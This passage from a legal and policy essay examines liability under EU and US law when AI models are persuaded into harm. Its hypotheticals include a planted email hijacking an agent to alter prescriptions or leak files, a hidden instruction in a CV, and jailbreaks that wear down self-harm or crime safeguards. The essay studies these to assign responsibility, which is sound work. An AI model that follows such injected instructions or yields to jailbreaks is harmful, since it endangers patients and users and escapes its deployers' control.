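- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that changes a patient's medicine on a stranger's instructions seems to qualify too, because nobody could want the product to do that. A chatbot's slow drift over hundreds of messages is less obviously a malfunction.

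Once the claimant has established a defect, a court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. An agent's logs may make it easy to trace its actions to a stranger's instructions. Suicide usually has several causes, so the family would probably need a further presumption, which applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family would then have to show only that the defect was a likely cause. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such difficulty, and the claimant needn't explain how the AI system works.

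The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, a vendor might produce the full conversation to show that the chatbot refused throughout. Reed Smith reports that Finland's and Sweden's proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

### What the manufacturer can say in defence

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that runs a chatbot on its own servers has that control, so it can't use this defence by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

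The missing-update rule is hard to apply to persuadability because there may be no update that cures it. A vendor could argue that it withheld nothing. A claimant could answer that an update making the agent ask before changing a prescription would have kept patients safe, even if the model stayed just as easy to fool.

The manufacturer can also try to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts would look at the most advanced knowledge accessible, not at what the company's staff knew. The defence is weak against a claim based on persuadability in general, which vendors have publicly acknowledged. It also doesn't help a vendor that knew about a defect and couldn't fix it, because it only concerns whether anybody could have discovered the defect.

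A vendor has a better argument if someone hijacked its agent with an entirely new technique. It would argue that the technique revealed a separate defect, and the claimant would argue that it was a new way to exploit a known one. Knowledge gained after the product's release can count if the vendor still controls it. Member states may drop the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith expects Finland to continue excluding it.

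Developers and deployers have only limited ways to shift liability to each other. The maker of a defective component isn't liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product. For example, a model developer could argue that the deployer caused the danger by letting an agent change prescriptions without approval. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and a vendor can't limit this liability through a contract with the injured person.

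### When an attacker or the user contributed

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when it and the defect together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". The rule covers the author of a planted email, provided the agent was defective.

In the Californian example, the deployer owed $180,000 of the patient's $300,000 loss. Under the directive, it would owe the whole sum, as long as national law compensates the pain and distress at that value. It could try to recover some of the money from the attacker, but it would bear the loss if the attacker were never found.

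Article 13 would also help the victim of a criminal whom the chatbot had assisted, but only after a court had found the chatbot defective. The vendor would argue that the public isn't entitled to a chatbot that no criminal can mislead. That argument would be much weaker if a one-line excuse was enough to get instructions for a poisoning.

The injured person's own fault, by contrast, may reduce or eliminate the damages. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. In the self-harm case, the vendor would point to the user's persistence, but a court would first have to decide that a suicidal person, perhaps a child, was at fault. The directive leaves much of that decision to national courts.

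### Which losses count

A successful claimant can recover only for the damage listed in Article 6: death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a company can't claim for its own loss.

| Loss | Does the directive compensate it? |
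|---|---|
| A user dies or becomes ill after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes |
| A patient falls ill after a hijacked agent changes a prescription | Yes |
| A hijacked agent erases a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for the resulting material loss |
| It erases a self-employed designer's client files | No, because the data has a professional use |
| It sends a company's confidential bid to a competitor | No |
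| It sends a patient's records to a stranger | Not for the breach of privacy alone |

Business losses are therefore excluded in two ways. Companies can't claim, and self-employed people can't claim for data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. The rule for property is more generous, so damage to a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family photographs counts. The recitals also exclude pure economic loss, so a consumer whose agent wires money to a thief probably has no claim under this law either.

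The patient whose records leaked may have a claim under the Union's General Data Protection Regulation, usually against the organisation that handled the records. After hackers took data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that people can be compensated for fear that their data will be misused, and that the agency couldn't avoid paying merely because criminals had taken the data. A company that lost its bid would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

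### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers a model

Some of the cybersecurity requirements that courts must consider under Article 7 come from the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" is broader than the wording in the American definitions, and persuadability is a susceptibility in the ordinary sense of the word.

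The Act still requires a cyber threat. It takes this term from an earlier EU law, which defines it broadly as something that could harm information systems, their users and other people. A planted email clearly qualifies. The definition might also cover some jailbreaks, especially those that help with hacking, but the self-harm case fits badly because it has no attacker.

The Act covers "products with digital elements", and many models reach their users in ways that fall outside that category. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the boundary. As Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains, an app that runs on the user's device is a product, while software that runs elsewhere and that the user merely visits through a browser generally isn't. The Act also covers processing on a manufacturer's servers if the manufacturer designed it, or took responsibility for its design,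 and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Applied to models, these rules give the following results:

| How the user reaches the model | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Only through a browser | Generally no |
| Through its developer's own phone or desktop app | Probably yes, as processing the app needs |
| Through another company's app, which rents the model online | The app yes, the rented model probably not |
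| By buying a copy to run on a computer | Yes, if the computer or software connects to other devices or networks |

The Cyber Resilience Act can therefore cover a model when somebody opens it in an app but not when they open the same model in a browser. The Product Liability Directive covers online software as well, so a user of the browser version can still bring a claim under it, but they may be unable to point to a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act.

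### Reports within 24 hours, and fuller duties in 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users and report severe security incidents on a similar timetable. These duties are compulsory, unlike the disclosure practices that vendors designed for themselves.

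If a planted email makes a desktop agent send out its user's files, the 24 hours begin once the vendor has reliable evidence that a malicious person did this without the system owner's permission. Neither a researcher's demonstration nor a distressed user wearing down a chatbot triggers the duty.

The Commission's guidance also says that a manufacturer needn't report a vulnerability if it already knew before 11 September that the vulnerability was being actively exploited. An attack that exploits a new route through a particular product is better seen as revealing something new to report. But a vendor might argue that prompt injection is a single vulnerability that criminals were exploiting long before 11 September, so it never has to report a new wording as a vulnerability. Even if that argument succeeded, a serious theft of data could still be a reportable incident.

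When the Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, build products to meet essential requirements and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. Government buyers covered by the Act's procurement rule must also take those requirements into account. One essential requirement is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If read without qualification, this requirement might keep every general model off the market, because all of them seem persuadable to some extent.

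The guidance avoids that result. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate cybersecurity risk, but requires them to sufficiently address the risk that remains. If available safeguards aren't enough, manufacturers may have to change the product's functions or intended purpose. A vendor could comply by preventing an agent from sending files without approval.

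The guidance doesn't bind courts, however, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that there was not yet an official technical standard that would let manufacturers presume they complied. Until the main duties apply, a claimant can't use a breach of them to obtain Article 10's presumption of a defect. The presumption could be powerful after then, at least where the breached requirement was meant to prevent the injury in question.

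### The AI Act's rule against manipulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, comes closer to mentioning persuadability. It requires high-risk AI systems to hold up when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a weakness to change how a system is used, how well it works or what it produces. Developers must also, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The measures need only suit the circumstances and risks, so the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

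High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, so Article 15 clearly applies to David C's example of a candidate who hides an order to the model in a CV. The candidate is allowed to submit a CV but not to control the recruiter's assessment. Ordinary office agents and companion chatbots usually aren't high-risk, so the article wouldn't apply to them.

Jailbreaks are also harder to fit into the wording, because the user isn't obviously a third party. Article 15 separately requires systems to withstand errors and inconsistencies, which could cover safeguards that weaken without an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in how the Act handles robustness and cybersecurity, including gaps between its legal terms and machine-learning research.

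None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment didn't roll back obligations already in force. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must test them against attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' cybersecurity. The Act's preamble lists getting around safety measures, which includes jailbreaking, as one concern. But because these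 duties concern large-scale harm, a family harmed by one conversation would struggle to show that the duties were meant to prevent its loss, as the presumption in Article 10 requires.

### How far persuadability is already a defect

Together, these laws support the claim that EU law already treats some persuadability as a defect. A model's susceptibility to persuasion can count as a vulnerability, a vulnerability can make a product defective, and the manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party exploits it. American law gives people harmed through a planted email no equally direct way to get compensation.

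A vendor can answer that this argument is circular. Article 13 applies only if the product is defective, and the recital about attackers covers only a vulnerability that leaves the product short of the safety people are entitled to. The vendor would say the public isn't entitled to expect a general model that always resists persuasion if nobody can build one. The recitals help courts interpret the directive, but they can't make a product defective if it isn't defective under Article 7.

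That answer rebuts the claim that every persuadable model is defective. It is much less convincing for an agent that can change a prescription because of a stranger's email. The public can accept that models are sometimes fooled and still expect manufacturers to prevent a fooled model from endangering patients. For the self-harm case, the result is likely to depend on how easily the safeguards failed and what the vendor could have done about it. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that clarifying judgments will take some time, because they must concern products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

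## Who should bear the loss, and what a defect label would encourage

To decide how safe a model ought to be, a court needs some view of who should pay when somebody fools it. Economists who study law often answer that a loss should fall on the "least cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. If someone who can't prevent the accidents has to pay instead, the accidents will keep happening.

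### Preventing a hijacking

With an office agent, the developer controls the model's training, the deployer controls the agent's permissions, and the user controls what the agent reads. In an invented example, 1,000 companies deploy agents built on the same model, and hijackings cause $30 million of losses a year. Better training would cost the developer $2 million a year and prevent 30% of the losses. Requiring approval before an agent sends files to a new recipient would cost each deployer $4,000, or $4 million in all, and prevent 70%. Having users check every message before the agent reads it would prevent 80% but take $40 million worth of working time.

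| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $30 million | $30 million |
| Users | $40 million | $6 million | $46 million |
| Developer | $2 million | $21 million | $23 million |
| Deployers | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| Developer and deployers | $6 million | $6.3 million | $12.3 million |

(The last row assumes that better training also stops 30% of the losses the approval step misses.)

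Users should not bear the loss here, because their precaution costs more than the losses. Deployers can prevent the losses more cheaply than any other single party, but the total cost is lowest when the developer acts too. A law that put the whole loss on deployers might not achieve that. Once deployers had added the approval step, better training would save them another $2.7 million a year between them, at a cost of $2 million. But each deployer would gain only $2,700, and no small company can make a developer retrain a model for that amount. Deployers could switch to a developer with better training if they had figures to compare. Otherwise, the developer needs to bear some of the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that a 2026 Colorado law splits responsibility this way in certain discrimination cases, according to the relative fault of developers and deployers.

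Scholars disagree about who should bear most of the loss. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) argues that the developer is generally the least cost avoider, because it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. The paper would still hold users responsible for risks they understand, as when a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's analysis. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), would also put primary responsibility on the leading developers, with a share on the companies that host and deploy their models. For securities law, the Cato Institute would instead put primary responsibility on the broker that uses a general model, because the broker has a compliance team and can prevent violations more easily than the model's developer.

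These positions conflict less than they seem to, because prevention often depends on knowing how people will use the model. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) observes that deployers and users have more of this information, and that rules aimed further up the supply chain are blunter. The developer of a general model can't tell whether an agent will handle a clinic's prescriptions or a florist's orders. But expertise matters too. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear the risk of a prompt injection they couldn't have foreseen. If a clinic only subscribes to an agent, the company that built the agent and chose its default permissions is the better target for liability.

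### When the user is the criminal

In the criminal-help case, the user could prevent the harm most easily by not committing the crime. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone who has no money or expects to get away with it. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) therefore looks for the cheapest "deterrable" cost avoider, meaning the party that can most easily prevent the harm among those whom liability would influence. In this case that is usually the developer, which trains the model to refuse and, on its own service, can run filters and suspend accounts. A deployer has fewer options than it does with a hijacked agent, because there are no permissions to revoke. The self-harm case is similar, since the threat of bearing the loss is unlikely to deter a distressed user.

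Even so, the developer may have no reasonable way to prevent a particular crime. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. The developer could have prevented this only by making the model a worse teacher for everyone. By contrast, if a model explains how to poison someone after a one-line excuse, a better filter would inconvenience few people. There is a good case for making the developer pay for the poisoning but a poor one for the wallet theft, even if the wallet's owner never recovers anything from the thief.

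### Why nobody calls a deceived clerk defective

If a caller tricks a bank clerk into paying out a customer's savings, the bank normally repays the customer. It may retrain its staff and lower the amount a clerk can pay out alone, but nobody calls the clerk defective. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Several scholars, including Lior, would apply a similar rule to AI.

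The comparison fits a hijacked agent well. The deployer delegates work to something outsiders can deceive, profits from doing so, and decides how much authority to delegate. A customer whose files were sent to the wrong place could sue the deployer without finding out what was wrong inside the model.

The comparison with an employee works less well as a test of fault. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a clerk who accepts a convincing forgery may have been careful. Some of a model's failures are easy to judge by this standard. The law firm Foley gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and asks for the money in the cash drawer, which no worker would hand over. But in one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user gets instructions for a chemical weapon by convincing a model that they are for defending against one. A reasonable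 person might have believed the story too, yet the developer could still be at fault for failing to monitor the user's requests. In another, a user shows one chatbot signs that she is suicidal, and a week later a second chatbot from the same company tells her about tall buildings nearby. An employee in the second chatbot's place would not have been careless, even though the company had both conversations.

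The comparison also fails on scale, because attempts cost almost nothing and one attack may work on every copy of a model. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a loss in any year. With separate clerks, about ten companies lose money in a typical year, and an insurer can plan for that. With a shared model, in the extreme case, all 1,000 companies lose money in one year out of 100 and none do in the other 99. The average is the same, but in the bad year the insurer needs a hundred times as much money as it would in a typical year with separate clerks.

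Logue would make AI companies pay for all physical injuries from their systems regardless of fault, but only if those injuries are independent enough to insure. Injuries from one widely shared attack might not be, which weakens part of his argument. But unlike a bank with its clerks, a developer can retrain every copy of a model at once. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for a weakness all the copies share, especially as nobody can sue or dismiss the model.

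### What a defect label would encourage

In theory, a company that expects to pay for hijackings will spend more on preventing them. The best evidence for this comes from other industries. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits helped to start car recalls, and studies finding that companies feared damage to their reputation more than the financial loss. We don't yet know whether lawsuits lower attack success rates. A defect label would also make it riskier for vendors to boast about security, because a plaintiff could compare a vendor's advertisements with the vendor's own test results. Laws against false claims already create some of that risk.

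Compensation would help victims most, but only if the defendant has the money or insurance to pay it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A small deployer might therefore lose a lawsuit and be unable to pay.

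Insurers that do offer cover could also make companies safer by charging careless ones more. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code sent to a phone) standard practice. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower premiums. Both accounts may be right. Insurers can spread a precaution that experts agree on, but experts agree much less about how to stop a model from being persuaded.

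A defect label could also make models less useful. A developer whose model answers questions about safe doses of a medicine earns little from each patient it helps, but might have to pay for each one who uses the answer to take an overdose. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would give the developer a reason to make the model "clam up" far too often. Vaccines offer some support for this worry. After Congress shielded manufacturers from liability, research flourished and several new vaccines won approval. The worry matters less for the hijacked agent, because users lose little when an agent ignores a stranger's order to send out files.

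Companies might also test less, because a test that finds a weakness can become evidence that they knew about it. Ramakrishnan points to similar behaviour in litigation over toxic substances, and finds it especially troubling for AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Schwarcz and Wolff similarly found that lawyers overseeing cyber insurance investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, since evidence of what a company knew can still increase punitive damages. Ramakrishnan's suggestions include charging extra damages to a developer that harmed someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, so that not knowing about a risk would cost the developer more than knowing.

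Open-weight models are a harder case, because their developers can't recall a copy or stop anyone from removing its refusals. Fear of liability might lead developers to stop publishing weights, which would deprive outside researchers of models to study and leave more power with a few large companies. Ramakrishnan thinks a victim could reasonably sue a developer that released a model without any safeguards, but is much less sure about suing one whose safeguards somebody else removed. Liability could also give developers a reason to publish weights, the riskier form of release, because someone injured with the help of an open model may never prove which model the criminal used, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps records of how people use it.

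Persuadability matters in only some of these cases. A criminal who can strip out a model's refusals doesn't need to persuade it, so the important decision was the developer's choice to publish a model with dangerous skills. But a company that builds an office agent on an open model wants to keep the safeguards. If an attacker hijacks that agent with a planted email, a court can judge the developer's training of the model much as it would for a closed model.

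If every model that can be persuaded were labeled defective, all models would be, and buyers would learn nothing from the label. Developers would also have little reward for cutting a model's attack success rate from 30% to 3%, because the model would still be labeled defective. The alternative-design test avoids this, since a developer can escape the label by making the improvement.

### Four policies compared

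The table compares four possible policies on these grounds.

| Policy | Does the victim get paid? | Needless refusals | Reason to test | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Usually, if the company can pay | Most likely | Strong, but findings can increase damages | Most at risk |
| Reasonable care, with a safe harbour for tested systems | Only if the company was careless and the safe harbour doesn't apply | Less likely | Strong for whatever the required test covers | Can survive if the release was reasonable |
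| Liability on the deployer | Only if the deployer can pay | Least likely from developers | Strong for deployers, weak for developers | Little affected |
| Disclosure of test results only | No | Unlikely | As strong as the disclosure rule | Little affected |

**Strict liability.** In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. One of Weil's arguments, as Ramakrishnan reports it, fits persuadability closely. To prove negligence, a victim has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, which is impossible if nobody knows how to prevent the failure. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as selling a drug can be if it is too harmful for anyone to use. The reply is legally sound, but a general model that helps millions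 of people is not much like that drug, so Weil has identified a real gap in negligence law.

Other supporters of strict liability would limit it to catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would impose strict liability when a frontier model causes, for example, at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. It exempts deployers and users, but holds developers of open-weight models liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, but would cap the amount and hold only the developer liable.

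Disasters, however, are where liability gives the weakest incentives, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Expected total for everyone |
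|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. A negligence rule can improve on this if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer would then do better by spending $50 million on the advanced programme and avoiding liability than by choosing the basic one. But if a court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer still saves money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan concludes that the worst risks also need regulation before anything goes wrong.

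**Reasonable care with a safe harbour.** Ramakrishnan mainly proposes a negligence rule that makes carelessness easier to prove. A victim could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover some purely financial losses from such conduct, though American law now mostly rules this out.

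A safe harbour would protect companies that meet a testing standard. According to the law firm Pillsbury, California's SB 813 would have had private organisations certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in injury and property suits unless they caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The organisation Fathom backed the bill, which Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports did not fully advance that year. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license similar verifiers.

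OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for disasters if they didn't act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill defines a disaster much as the Future of Life Institute does, but the legal result is nearly the opposite. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objects that such a law reduces liability to "compliance rituals".

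A safe harbour that gave full immunity would be especially dangerous for persuadability, because test results go out of date quickly and the developer would have no reason to respond to new attacks. It would be safer to treat a recent test against adaptive attackers as evidence of reasonable care. A victim could rebut that evidence by showing that the developer had ignored a newer attack.

**Liability on the deployer.** The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argues that liability should attach to applications, not to the underlying models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* would give certain developers immunity from civil suits. VentureBeat describes the bill as offering limited liability in exchange for transparency, so that professionals can see what is inside the tools they use. Deployer liability works best when the deployer is a hospital or bank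 that can restrict an agent's permissions. It works badly when a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, because the deployer may have only bought access to the chatbot and be unable to retrain its refusals. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair a model.

Schwarcz and Wolff come closest to defending a disclosure-only policy, though they accept that liability is useful for some AI risks. They praise California's SB 53 for requiring reports about risks and safeguards, and argue that cyber insurers struggled partly because companies didn't have to report most attacks. Published attack success rates would also help the 1,000 deployers in the invented example, who could choose a better-trained model without having to organise. In a piece published by LawAI, Weil, who wants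 liability to be the centre of AI policy, concedes that it can't solve the shortage of shared safety research. A developer that pays to find a better defence against prompt injection may see much of the benefit go to its competitors.

Disclosure doesn't help a patient whose prescription a hijacked agent has already changed, so a liability rule is needed too. The best approach in that case is probably to require reasonable care from both the developer and the deployer, make the patient's claim easier to prove, as Ramakrishnan proposes, and require test results to be published. When a model helps someone commit a crime, the duty of care should fall mainly on the developer.
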